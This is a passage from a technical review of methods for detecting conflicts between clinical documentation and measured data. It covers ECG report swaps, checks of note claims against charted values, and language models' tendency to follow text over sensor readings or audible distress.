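Khan and Siddique retrained the program without each loss in turn. Without the contrastive loss, it caught 34% of full swaps instead of 98%. Removing the swap loss mainly reduced detection of partial swaps, from 89% to 84%. Removing the temporal loss raised the share of cross-visit pairs flagged from 86.4% to 87.9%, so this loss had little effect. This may be because the contrastive loss makes no exception for repeat patients. If the closest other report in a batch is from the same patient's next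 visit, the contrastive loss pushes it away while the temporal loss pulls it closer.

### Four tests

The results come from 78,552 records of 16,061 patients who were not in the training data. In a full swap, Khan and Siddique replaced the report with one from another patient chosen at random. In a partial swap, they replaced half of the interpretation's 500 word weights with another patient's, so the result doesn't correspond to any readable text. In a same-label swap, they used a report from another patient whose ECG had the same label, normal or abnormal. The last test paired texts from two visits by the same patient. They counted these pairs as sound, so any flag was a false positive.

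The table gives the share of pairs flagged when each method's threshold allows a 5% false-positive rate on correct pairs.

| Method | Full swap | Partial swap | Same-label swap | Same patient, other visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 97.6% | 90.3% | 97.7% | 87.0% |
| Logistic regression on text similarity | 89.1% | 32.5% | 89.2% | 58.1% |
| Word overlap | 84.4% | 24.4% | 84.1% | 50.8% |
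| Character overlap | 45.7% | 13.6% | 46.0% | 26.0% |

The trained program is clearly the best at finding swaps, especially partial ones. But the same-label test was no harder than the random one. The label comes from keywords and separates only normal from abnormal, so a same-label swap can still pair an electrocardiogram showing atrial fibrillation with a report of an old heart attack. Real mix-ups may involve patients who are more alike than those in the test. Krummrey, Sauter and Hautz (2024) found in *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department* that wrong-patient orders were more likely between patients of the same sex. Patients on the same cardiology ward may well share a diagnosis too.

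In the paper's example of a missed swap, one patient's interpretation described a normal rhythm of 81 beats per minute with premature ventricular contractions (PVCs, or early extra beats) and called the ECG borderline. The other patient's report read "Sinus rhythm with PVC(s), Borderline ECG". The two texts agree, so comparing their findings could not have revealed the swap.

In the example of a false positive, the interpretation included a heart rate of 40 beats per minute and large fluctuations in the measurements, but its conclusion was that the ECG was normal. The report read "Sinus rhythm, Normal ECG". Khan and Siddique attribute the flag to the difference in detail between the texts. But 40 is well below the usual adult range of 60 to 100, and a clinician would normally report it. Either the software missed beats or the report omitted a slow heart rate, and a clinician would want to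 know which. The flag is therefore a false positive only if the system is meant to detect linkage errors alone.

### Another visit or another patient

Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation in March and, after treatment, a normal rhythm in May. A program compares the March interpretation with a report that reads "Sinus rhythm, Normal ECG". The report could be the patient's own from May or a stranger's. The program gives both the same score if the wording is the same, and even a much larger language model could not tell from the text alone which it was.

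New damage to the heart, a change in electrical conduction or a new drug can alter an ECG in this way. Training also makes the program sensitive to small differences between tracings, because the program has to distinguish each interpretation from the most similar wrong report. Khan and Siddique don't report how many of the flagged cross-visit pairs showed a real clinical change and how many differed only in wording or minor measurements.

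Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The table below also includes a more realistic partial swap, in which the first half of one patient's interpretation is followed by the second half of another's.

| Correct pairs flagged | Full swaps caught | Spliced texts caught | Same patient, other visit, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| 5% | 97.7% | 73.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 99.7% | 84.3% | 90.3% |

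Even at the strictest setting, the program flags more than three-quarters of the cross-visit pairs. At 5%, the figure is 82.8% in this table but 87.0% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Quadrupling the weight of the temporal loss lowered the share of cross-visit pairs flagged to 73%, but it also lowered detection of full swaps to 93% and of partial swaps to 77%.

A hospital that compares each ECG with the report from the same visit should expect to flag about 5% of its repeat patients, not 87%, because their texts are correct pairs like any others. The 87% rate applies when a system compares texts from different visits. Some of those flags are arguably right, because Khan and Siddique define the task as deciding whether two texts describe the same clinical event. An old report attached to today's ECG is an error even if both belong to the same patient.

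### Where the two texts come from

The results are weak evidence about disagreement between a sensor and a note, because the interpretation and the report are not independent. Zhang and colleagues used software to measure every heartbeat in each tracing, then had GPT-4o write the interpretation from both the measurements and the report.

Their example shows how this can hide a disagreement. The report's diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, a rhythm without the small P wave that normally precedes each beat, but the software measured a P wave lasting 94 milliseconds. GPT-4o's interpretation describes distinct P waves as absent, which is consistent with the report. The software was probably wrong, but the text that represents the signal in this experiment no longer contains the conflict.

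The reports probably weren't written by clinicians either. Zhang and colleagues describe them as expert reports, but Gow and colleagues released only the reports generated by the ECG machines, with links to the cardiologists' reports but not their text. MIMIC's documentation page *machine measurements* also describes the report fields as text from the machine. The experiment therefore seems to compare a machine's report with a language model's expansion of that report.

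This helps to explain why simple word overlap catches 84% of full swaps. Khan and Siddique acknowledge the shared origin and tested its effect by removing every word the two texts shared. Detection fell from 97.6% to 83.3% for full swaps and from 73.7% to 31.5% for spliced texts. They take the remaining detection of full swaps as a sign that the program uses clinical content as well as shared wording. That is likely, but the content may still come from the report, because GPT-4o can turn "atrial fibrillation" into "irregular RR intervals", and removing shared words doesn't remove the paraphrase. A monitor and a nurse do not copy from each other, so in practice correct pairs would probably match less closely and mismatches would be harder to find.

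All the errors were also artificial, and none resembled the NHS England case, in which a whole ECG went to the wrong patient. In a case like that, the interpretation and report would still describe the same tracing, so the conflict score would stay low.

### Comparing the tracing itself with the report

Other models compare the waveform directly with text. *TRACE* (2026) trains one encoder for tracings and one for reports. For each tracing *i* in a batch, the training penalty is

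−ln [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *r*ⱼ / *τ*) ],

where *z* is the encoding of a tracing, *r* that of a report, and *τ* is 0.07. The penalty is small when the tracing is much more similar to its own report than to the others. *TRACE* also applies the same penalty in reverse, from each report to the tracings.

*From Token to Rhythm* (2025) also compares individual heartbeats with sentences, which could help a review trigger show the clinician which sentence doesn't fit the tracing. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) uses several types of clinical report and picks one at random each time a tracing comes up in training, so that the model cannot rely only on the features that are easiest to match.

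Any of these models could be used to flag an electrocardiogram and report with a low similarity score, and GPT-4o would not need to rewrite the report. But Khan and Siddique point out that models in this line of research learn from pairs that their designers assume are correct. The models are usually built for diagnosis, so a hospital would have to test how well they find mismatched reports. They would also miss a swap between two patients with the same findings.

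Many conflicts would come from misread tracings. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) reported that physicians had to revise 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements in 4,297 consecutive ECGs. Software may have improved since then, but misreadings at a similar rate would greatly outnumber mix-ups between patients. Catching misreadings would be useful, though the reviewer would need to correct the reading instead of searching for another patient.

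### How often ECGs go to the wrong patient

Published figures give only a rough idea of how often staff assign ECGs to the wrong patient. *ElectroCardioGuard* (Seják, Sido and Žahour, 2023) estimates the rate at about 2%, based on work with a Prague hospital that had found mix-ups in its ECG database. The paper's program could tell whether two tracings belonged to one person with 94.3% accuracy on a public dataset and 92.1% on the hospital's, and the paper uses this gap as the error rate instead of auditing the records. Differences between the two groups of patients could also explain the gap.

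Identification errors are better documented for laboratory specimens. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* counted 1,023 reported identification errors among about 2 million specimens in 2005, or roughly 1 in 2,000. The rate in the emergency department was about twice as high. By 2014, after the hospital had changed its procedures, the overall rate was about 1 in 65,000.

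Automated checks can find more errors. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* reports that one check in a radiotherapy clinic found 35 wrong patient identifiers in 2016, in about 1% of treatment plans. Some may have been typing errors that matched no other patient.

Incident reports show that mix-ups happen but can't be used to calculate a rate, because many mix-ups go unreported and the total number of tests is unknown. NHS England found 17 earlier reports of reprinted ECGs since 2008, none of which had led to harm. ECRI (2016), a patient safety organization, analysed 7,613 wrong-patient events of all kinds from 181 healthcare organizations. In one event, described in ICU Management & Practice (2016), a patient with an abnormal ECG was given another patient's clearance for surgery, had the operation and was later found unresponsive.

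A trigger's usefulness depends heavily on the true rate of mix-ups, which is uncertain. Based on the main results for full swaps, about 28% of flags would be real mix-ups if that rate were 2%, but only about 1% if it were 1 in 2,000.

### Telling a changed patient from a different one

The shape of an ECG depends partly on the person, so earlier tracings can help where the text cannot. Seják and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability *f* that two tracings come from the same patient. To check a new tracing *v* against a patient's earlier tracings *p*ⱼ, they take a weighted average:

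Σ *q*ⱼ*f*(*v*, *p*ⱼ) / Σ *q*ⱼ.

The weight *q*ⱼ is larger when tracing *j* resembles the patient's other tracings, which limits the influence of any tracing already filed in the wrong record. The weighting matters only when the patient has at least three earlier tracings.

In the simulation, hospital staff filed 1,000 new tracings and assigned 20 to the wrong patient. The training data came from CODE-15%, a public dataset. PTB-XL is another public dataset, and IKEM is a hospital in Prague.

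| Dataset | Mix-ups caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | 18 | 22 |
| PTB-XL | 9 | 3 |
| IKEM | 5 | 2 |

The threshold was meant to catch 95% of mix-ups, but it caught a quarter of them at the hospital that had asked for the system. A lower threshold could catch 95% there too, but only about 8% of the flags would be correct, which implies roughly 220 false alarms per 1,000 tracings. Seják and colleagues recommend training the system further on each hospital's own data.

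They did not test how heart disease affects the comparison, so it isn't clear how often a new heart attack would make a patient's ECG look like someone else's. The match also weakens over time. According to *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026), many studies report near-perfect identification within one recording session, but the few that compare sessions days to years apart find much worse results. *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (2026), which tests recordings up to five years apart, likewise reports that ECGs can still identify people over time, but less reliably.

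The method does not help with a patient's first ECG, and earlier tracings may be stored in a duplicate record. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* estimates that about 5 to 10% of hospital records are duplicates.

Age and sex can rule out some swaps, but many pairs of patients share both. Time stamps can show that a report belongs to a different visit if the clocks agree, but Gow and colleagues warn that most of their ECG machines were not synchronized to an outside time source. A check for exact duplicates may be more dependable for the "copy" button error. If the machine saves the reprint as a new file, the same waveform appears under two names, and two separate recordings would almost never be identical.

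Comparing the report with its tracing and the tracing with earlier ones should give different patterns for different problems:

| What happened | Report and its tracing | New and earlier tracings |
|---|---|---|
| The report belongs to another patient | Conflict | Match |
| The whole ECG belongs to another patient | Match | Conflict |
| The machine misread the tracing | Conflict | Match |
| The patient's heart has changed | Match | Match, perhaps a weak one |

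If an ECG matches a patient's earlier tracings poorly, the patient's heart may have changed or the ECG may be misfiled. If the patient is still in the hospital, the reviewer can check the wristband and record another ECG. If the new ECG resembles the disputed one, the heart has probably changed. If it resembles the earlier tracings, the disputed ECG may belong to someone else, although a brief rhythm disturbance that has since stopped would produce the same result.

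## Statements in notes checked against charted measurements

The conflict score for electrocardiogram reports compares two whole texts, so a high score does not show which sentence is wrong. A claim-level check compares a single statement in a note, such as "afebrile overnight" (no fever during the night), with the relevant charted measurements. The reviewer can then see the statement and the measurements side by side. Choosing which measurements to compare is difficult, because small changes to the selection rule can reverse the result.

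### One statement, step by step

In an invented example, a nurse files a note at 07:00 that includes "afebrile overnight". The program extracts an entity (temperature), a value (no fever) and a time (overnight). It needs a numeric threshold for fever, and 38.0 °C is a usual choice. It then looks for the patient's temperatures. The database may have separate items for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a program that searches only one will miss readings.

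Here the program finds 38.4 °C at 21:00, 37.7 at midnight, 37.3 at 04:00 and 37.2 at 06:15. With a tolerance of 0.1 °C for differences between thermometers, only a reading of at least 38.1 contradicts the note. Only the 21:00 reading is that high, so whether the program finds a contradiction depends on how far back it looks.

| Window before the note | Readings in the window (°C) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
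| 30 minutes | None | Missing |
| 1 hour | 37.2 | Consistent |
| 8 hours | 37.7, 37.3, 37.2 | Consistent |
| 12 hours | 38.4, 37.7, 37.3, 37.2 | Contradictory |

If the nurse meant the whole shift since 19:00, the note is wrong and the 12-hour window correctly flags it. If the nurse meant only the hours since the patient fell asleep at 22:00, the note is right and the flag is a false alarm. Even then, a doctor who reads only the note will not learn that the patient had a fever ten hours earlier.

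A wider window does not always produce more contradictions. "Afebrile overnight" is a claim about every reading in the window, so further readings can contradict it but cannot rescue it. "Temp 38.4" claims only that one such reading exists, so further readings can rescue it but cannot contradict it. If *x*ᵢ are the charted values in the window, *c* is the fever threshold and *d* the tolerance, the first kind of claim is contradictory when

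max *x*ᵢ ≥ *c* + *d*,

and a claim of a single value *v* is consistent when

min |*x*ᵢ − *v*| ≤ *d*.

A designer who widens the window to avoid false alarms about single values will therefore create more of them for statements like "afebrile overnight".

### How often notes and tables disagree

*EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public benchmark for this task. It compared 105 of the longer notes in MIMIC-III, the intensive care database used for the mortality models, with 13 of the database's tables. Annotators labelled 4,101 entities, of which 3,011 had a number, such as "WBC 10.0" (a white blood cell count), and 1,090 needed only a matching entry, such as "Vancomycin was started". The main experiments left out statements like "BP was stable", because tables can express them in many ways. "Afebrile overnight" would also fall into that group.

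The benchmark has two labels. An entity is consistent if every detail the note gives about it, including the value and date, matches the tables exactly. It is inconsistent if any detail differs or the tables have no such entry. The researchers treat neither source as the truth, since both can contain errors.

By this standard, 1,168 entities (28%) were inconsistent. The share was 38% in discharge summaries, which physicians write at the end of a stay, and about 20% in both physician and nursing notes.

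Many of these mismatches would not worry a clinician. About 56% concerned time, and 58% of those, or about a third of all discrepancies, were off by one hour, possibly because of the record software. If each one-hour difference concerned a different entity, a tolerance of one hour would have cut the share of inconsistent entities from 28% to about 19%. Kwon and colleagues also warn that de-identifying MIMIC-III may have created mismatches absent from the hospital's original records.

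When a nursing or physician note gives no time, the matching rule accepts any matching value charted from the day before the note to the day after. With hourly charting, that is about 70 heart rates, so a mistyped rate has a fair chance of matching one by accident. The note from the nurse who wrote "pulse 48" while the monitor showed 140 would count as consistent if a pulse of 48 had been charted the previous day. The benchmark tests whether notes and tables document the same facts, not whether they agree about the patient's current condition.

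The researchers also built CheckEHR, a program in which a language model works through eight steps. The model splits the note by topic, extracts entities, classifies how the note expresses their times, picks the tables to search and rewrites each statement as a table row. It then checks that row for invented details, converts the values to the database's format and writes a query.

The best version used GPT-3.5 and reached 61% recall and 49% precision. Unusually, recall here means the share of all human-labelled entities that the program found and labelled correctly, and precision means the share of its extracted entities that it labelled correctly. Both include correct "consistent" verdicts, so neither measures false alarms.

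CheckEHR chose the right label for 86% of the entities it had extracted correctly. A program that labeled every entity consistent would have been right about 72% of the time, so the improvement is modest. Most of the difficulty was in the steps before the comparison. In a test on a quarter of the notes, recall was 76% when the researchers supplied the correct entities, and 93% when they also supplied the times, the tables and the finished rows.

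### Statements that need interpretation

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) released a harder benchmark, EHR-ReasonCon, with 8,042 entities from 105 notes. To check "anaemia on admission", a program has to supply the haemoglobin threshold for anaemia and compare it with readings from around the day of admission. For a bacterial culture, it may have to match the sample, organism, antibiotic and test result together. If a note says that a patient had no fever on days 3 to 5 and became feverish on day 6, the program has to check every temperature from days 3 to 5 as well as the start of the fever.

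People find these statements harder too. Two annotators gave the same label to 89% of the entities both had identified, compared with 94% in a smaller check for the earlier benchmark.

The new program, EHR-INSPECTOR, gives a language model eight tools for searching the tables. Two find the database item that matches a word in the note, one by spelling and one by meaning. Two others show which values an item usually takes and how each table groups its items. The remaining four retrieve records by time or value, such as every oxygen saturation above 90% during the admission. These retrieval tools mattered most. Removing the tools that match words to items slightly improved the scores, perhaps because a model that can read a long list of items does not need it narrowed.

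The program discards statements about the past or about plans before it checks the rest. In tests on a smaller set of notes, removing this filter lowered precision from 72% to 63%.

The best results came with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

| Note type | CheckEHR recall | CheckEHR precision | EHR-INSPECTOR recall | EHR-INSPECTOR precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 49% | 65% | 77% | 72% |
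| Physician notes | 28% | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| Nursing notes | 38% | 64% | 73% | 72% |

A second language model marked the answers and accepted clinically reasonable alternatives to the annotators' labels. Stricter marking lowered EHR-INSPECTOR's scores by 6 to 9 percentage points. On the simpler EHRCon task, EHR-INSPECTOR's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86%, compared with 61% for CheckEHR.

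A hospital may prefer an open model, which it can run on its own computers. The best open model in the comparison, Qwen3 32B, had a recall of 55 to 60%. MedGemma 27B, an open model specialized for medicine, did worse.

Nursing notes in this benchmark average 50 entities. At a precision of 72%, about 14 of the program's verdicts per note would be wrong or concern something the annotators had not labelled. The main results do not show how many of those are false flags.

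### When the tables have no matching entry

Both benchmarks label a statement inconsistent if the tables contain nothing about it. In EHR-ReasonCon, this was the reason for 49% of all inconsistencies and 58% of those in nursing notes. Nurses often describe observations and care that nobody enters in the structured record. For a trigger meant to detect disagreement between notes and tables, these flags are false alarms because the tables contain nothing that contradicts the notes.

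The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many flags a perfect checker would raise in each note:

| Note type | Entities labelled inconsistent | Flags per note | Flags per note without missing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) | 38 | 19 |
| Physician notes | 453 of 2,841 (16%) | 14 | 8 |
| Nursing notes | 286 of 1,704 (17%) | 8 | 4 |

A program that matched the benchmark's labels perfectly would raise about eight flags per nursing note, more than half of them for missing entries. The notes in the sample are longer than average, so ordinary notes would produce fewer. Even without the flags for missing entries, there would be too many to send to bedside staff, and many of those left concern times.

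Real programs would also add false flags through their own errors. EHR-INSPECTOR's most common error was to stop searching before it had enough evidence. When the rule treats a missing entry as an inconsistency, an unfinished search can easily produce a false flag.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a similar rule. It prompts a language model to mark information as inconsistent if it appears in the note but not in the record, although the prompt also describes the inconsistent label as "Clear contradiction". Information only in the record does not count against the note, because discharge notes are brief.

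A missing entry can still matter. If a nurse gives a drug and mentions it only in the note, a colleague who checks the medication chart may give it again. A better design would separate missing entries from contradictions and send a missing entry to a clinician only when it is urgent, such as a drug that was given but not charted.

Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, tested whether models can make this distinction. In one task, the claim is that a patient received a vaccine at a certain visit. A record of a completed vaccination supports the claim, and a record marked "not done" refutes it. The evidence conflicts if both records exist and is insufficient if neither does. The main tests used synthetic charts without free-text notes.

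GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, chose the correct label in only 49% of 900 cases with insufficient evidence. The share fell to 29% when the researchers explained how the charts mark a completed visit. Many of the earlier correct answers had been accidental, because the model reported a lack of evidence when it had simply failed to find the visit. When it found the visit, it often misread the information recorded there.

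In another test, on edited charts from 74 real patients, full instructions on how to read each record's status fixed the problem. Luna labelled 1 of 148 missing-evidence cases correctly without the instructions and all 148 with them. The instructions matter because an order for a drug does not prove that anyone gave it, and a value marked as entered in error is not a negative result. A hospital would have to write instructions like these for its own records and keep them up to date.

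### Copied and outdated text

A match between a note and the charted measurements is reassuring only if someone wrote the statement without drawing on those measurements. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, 50% of the text in residents' notes was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was newly typed or dictated. By 2022, the newly written share had fallen to 9%. Senior physicians copied less of their text (17%) but took more of it from templates (57%).

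Note templates can fill in values directly from the record, and every reviewed note imported its recent laboratory results this way. A program that checks those results against the laboratory table is comparing the table with itself. It should skip imported text, or at least exclude that text when reporting how often notes and tables agree.

Copied text can also leave an out-of-date statement in a new note. The reviewer in that study found about one such statement for every three notes. These statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text and later in a patient's stay, but both correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.15).

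A loose time window hides outdated values copied from earlier notes. If a physician copies yesterday's heart rate into today's note, a rule that accepts values from the day before will match it to yesterday's reading and mark the statement as consistent. A narrower window would catch the error. The program could also search earlier notes for the same sentence and date the statement from its first appearance.

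Copying is also common outside intensive care. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* covers 104 million notes, whose authors had copied from their own notes about as often as from other people's. The person who signed a note may therefore not have written a disputed sentence in it, and a reviewer may need to ask both the signer and the original author.

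The intensive care reviewer judged about 1.2 statements per note to be contradictory or outdated, while EHR-ReasonCon found about eight conflicts per physician note. The counts are not directly comparable, because the reviewer worked at another hospital and checked only copied text. Still, a difference that large suggests that exact matching flags many details a clinician would let pass.

Software that drafts notes from a recorded conversation may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied text in AI-assisted notes from emergency departments. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate, and such software can introduce its own errors.

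### Patients' own statements

Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, applied a similar check to what patients say. The researchers work at Verily, a health technology company, and designed the system to run behind a wellness coach that talks with patients about exercise. GPT-4o extracts statements from the conversation and stores them as short memories. It then compares each new memory with a summary of the patient's structured record and chooses one of four verdicts:

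- Agreement means that the statement matches the record.
- Contradiction means that it conflicts with the record.
- Gap means that the patient has reported something clinically useful that the record lacks, such as a new symptom.
- No clinical relevance covers routine matters such as step goals.

The system instructs the model to give less weight to old entries, such as a medication list from two years ago, but to keep trusting a recorded allergy whatever its age. The system has no fixed time window.

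Each discrepancy also gets a severity of low, medium or high, and a separate flag if it could pose an immediate danger. A discrepancy in which a patient takes half the prescribed dose might get a medium severity and still get the flag.

The test combined 432 real coaching sessions from 26 patients with 243 artificial sessions that each contained a planted discrepancy. The patients' medical records were synthetic. When the model received correct memories, it detected 84.4% of the planted discrepancies and 86.7% of the 83 that were critical to safety. When it had to extract the memories itself, these rates fell to 70.8% and 75.9%.

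Pugh and colleagues trace the 13.6-point loss in overall detection to extraction. Ten safety-critical cases went undetected because the stored memory lacked the relevant detail. In one example, the program merged a statement about taking a medicine into a general memory about lifestyle and dropped the drug's name. CheckEHR had the same weakness, so a hospital should test extraction separately before it attributes errors to the comparison step.

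These detection rates are weak evidence about contradictions, because the model labelled 176 of the 205 discrepancies it detected as gaps and 29 as contradictions. The main measure also counts any flag in the right session as a success. When the researchers required the model to cite at least one of the expected entries in the record, detection fell to 76.5% with correct memories and 62.6% with extracted ones.

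The model's severity grades would be a poor way to set priorities. It chose the expected grade for about a third of the discrepancies it detected, which is no better than picking one of the three grades at random. The expected grades came from another language model, not from clinicians, so some of the mismatch may be due to errors in the expected grades.

The nearest thing to a false-positive rate comes from the real sessions, which had no planted discrepancies. Of the model's 1,124 verdicts on them, none were contradictions and 16.6% were gaps, or about 187 flags in 432 sessions. The researchers reviewed these flags by hand and judged them to be genuine clinical information, such as changes in medication.

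Neither figure shows how the system would perform with real records. A real patient's new medicine will usually be missing from an invented record, so the test cannot show how many gaps a real record would have. The absence of false contradictions is encouraging, but fewer than 12 of the 1,124 statements agreed with anything in the record, so few overlapped with it closely enough to be wrongly flagged as contradicting it.

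A newer model, GPT-5.4, detected fewer discrepancies than GPT-4o: 73.3% with correct memories and 56.4% with extracted ones. It seemed to have a higher threshold for raising a flag. Pugh and colleagues prefer GPT-4o because they consider a missed discrepancy more dangerous than a false alarm, but their comparison of the two models does not include false alarms. They also did not test what happens after a flag.

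### Single statements and whole-record scores

A flag is quick to verify when it shows a specific statement from the notes beside the measurement that may contradict it. A nurse who sees "afebrile overnight" next to a reading of 38.4 °C at 21:00 can judge in seconds whether the two conflict and decide whether to take the temperature again. If the flag shows only a 10% risk of deterioration estimated from the notes and a 40% risk estimated from the measurements, the nurse has to search the record for the reason.

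A claim-level check can only test statements that have a counterpart in the charted measurements. "Looks grey and is working hard to breathe" may be the most important sentence in a note, but the tables may have no column to compare it with. The check can also pass a note with correct numbers and a wrong conclusion, such as one that lists a rising heart rate and a falling blood pressure and then calls the patient stable. A whole-record score is more likely to catch that error, but it may barely change when a single temperature is wrong.

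Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose a whole-record score that would sharpen this division by comparing the risk implied by the clinicians' written assessment with the risk implied by the measurements. Before training the text model, designers would remove the numbers from the notes so that the model learns from the clinicians' judgement rather than from repeated vital signs. They would keep phrases such as "lactate is climbing", because choosing to write that is itself a judgement.

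A claim-level check relies on the numbers removed for that score, so a hospital could run both on the same note with little overlap. The claim-level results could show the reviewer which statements conflict with the chart. If the score is high but no single statement conflicts, the reviewer would know to look at the overall assessment instead of searching for a typing error.

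## What language models do when a sensor and a text disagree

A hospital could give the monitor data and the notes to one large language model and ask for an assessment, instead of running a separate comparison. The comparison would be redundant if the model reliably reported conflicts, such as a note that gives a pulse of 48 while the monitor shows 140. In several recent tests, however, models mostly followed the text, and many of the tests gave them no way to report a conflict.

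### A user's claim against a motion sensor

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave language models sensor data and a sentence from the user that contradicted it. In a typical case, a smartwatch's motion data indicate walking, but the user claims to be sitting at a desk. The model had to pick the user's real activity from four options: one that matched the sensor data, one that matched the claim, and two that matched neither.

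The benchmark has 252 conflicts: 144 about physical activity, 48 from a smart home and 60 about health. The researchers generated all the sensor readings artificially from published statistics and clinical reference ranges. They tested four open models with 4, 8, 9 and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper's headline figure of 576 conflicts counts each of the 144 activity conflicts four times, once per model.

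In the activity cases, the models received 14 raw measurements with labels such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". They chose the user's answer in 90.0% to 100% of cases and the sensor's in at most 1.6%. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 88.8%, but that figure is the percentage of cases in which one model chose the user's answer minus the percentage in which it chose the sensor's.) The largest model did no better than the smallest. In the smart-home cases, where the sensor log includes room names, the models chose the user's answer 62.5% to 91.7% of the time, and the largest model did so least often.

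### Why the numbers carried so little weight

Language models split a number such as 0.2801 into fragments of text, and little in their training connects those fragments with walking, but a sentence about sitting at a desk nearly names one of the answer options. Training that rewards models for agreeing with people could also contribute. However, Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model, had no such training and still chose the user's answer in about 90% of the activity cases.

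Zhang and colleagues propose two measures for auditing how a model treats its sources. Both start from the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model just before it answers. Adding sensor data or a user's claim to the prompt changes these numbers, but only changes in about four directions, out of thousands, affect the scores of the four answer options.

The context integration ratio (CIR) is the part of the shift that can affect the answer, as a fraction of the whole:

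CIR = length of the answer-relevant part / length of the whole shift.

A random shift in a model with 4,096 dimensions would have a ratio of about √(4/4095), or 0.031. In the activity cases, the ratio was 0.027 to 0.080 for sensor data and 0.066 to 0.165 for the user's claim. The ratio for sensor data was at the level of a random shift only in Llama. In the other models it was somewhat higher, but the sensor data still had less effect than the claim.

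The authority alignment index (AAI) compares the two sources directly. If *F*ₛ is how strongly the sensor data push the scores towards the sensor's answer, and *F*ᵤ is how strongly the claim pushes them towards the user's, then

AAI = (*F*ₛ − *F*ᵤ) / (|*F*ₛ| + |*F*ᵤ|).

The index runs from −1, where the claim has all the influence, to +1, where the sensor does. It averaged −0.805 in the activity cases.

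The index is less dependable outside activity recognition, where its sign was the opposite of what the model did in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For example, the largest model had a slightly positive index in the smart-home cases but chose the user's answer 62.5% of the time. The index leaves out any preference the model has before receiving either source, and any effect that appears only when the model receives both, so a hospital would learn more from counting how often the model chooses each source's answer.

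When two of the models received sensor data without any contradictory claim, they were right only 28.6% to 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that the models could hardly interpret the sensor data, and a model that cannot tell walking from sitting in the data cannot detect when a text contradicts it.

### Health readings and an attempted correction

The health cases used labelled values with a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65, which are much closer to what a hospital chart contains. In these cases, the models no longer favoured the user's account over the sensor data.

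| Model | Sensor's answer | User's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.0% | 11.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 35 billion | 51.7% | 10.0% | 38.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem disappears or reverses when the data are easy to interpret. That conclusion is fair for the two Qwen models, although they were right only about half the time. The other two models mostly chose an option that neither source supported, more often than if they had guessed at random. Health questions also differ from activity questions in more than the format of the data. In a cleaner test, the researchers rewrote the same numerical data as descriptions. Llama's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, which is still below chance.

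The researchers also tried to correct the models by changing their internal states. They ran each model once with the full prompt and once with only the question and options, then blended the internal states from the two runs in a few layers, giving most of the weight to the second run. In two models, this raised accuracy on the activity cases from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step gave an accuracy of at most 12.5%.

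Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the corrected models had probably stopped following the user without starting to use the sensor. The blend weakens everything the prompt added to the question, including the sensor data. When no claim conflicted with the sensor data, accuracy also fell, to between 23.0% and 29.0%.

The benchmark defines the sensor as correct in every case. A bedside sensor may be wrong, as in Hsieh's example of a monitor that displayed a false fast heart rate, and a model that always followed the sensor would have been wrong there too. The models tested are also small, and a watch wearer's claim about sitting is a different kind of text from a nurse's record of a pulse. For a review trigger, the most important limit may be that none of the four answer options was "the sources conflict". The test therefore measured which source a model followed and could not show whether it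 would have reported the conflict.

### Reassuring words and audible distress

In *CliniCAST*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about conflicts. They used synthetic speech in which a patient says something like "I'm fine" while coughing, gasping or speaking very slowly. Combining 11 reassuring sentences, 12 diseases and 8 voices gave 1,056 clips. Two lung specialists reviewed the scripts and sounds, and an audit of 300 clips from the whole dataset found the intended sounds audible and plausible.

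The models had to label each clip "consistent" or "inconsistent". Five models produced usable answers:

| Model | Mismatches flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% |
| GPT-Audio | 29.0% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 22.5% |

Kim and colleagues call the failure text dominance: a model follows the words even when other evidence contradicts them. The results by disease suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Overall, the five models flagged 97.7% of the whooping cough clips and 91.4% of the pneumonia clips, but only 19.8% of the sepsis clips. The instructions listed coughing, wheezing, laboured breathing and gasping as signs of distress, but not lethargy or delayed replies, which were the signs of sepsis in this dataset. The models may have missed those signs, or heard them and not counted them as distress. For some conditions,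 "consistent" is also a defensible answer, because a person with the flat voice of Parkinson's disease can truthfully say that they feel fine.

The set contains no clips in which the words and sound match. A model that answered "inconsistent" every time would score 100%, so these figures don't show how many false alarms the models would raise.

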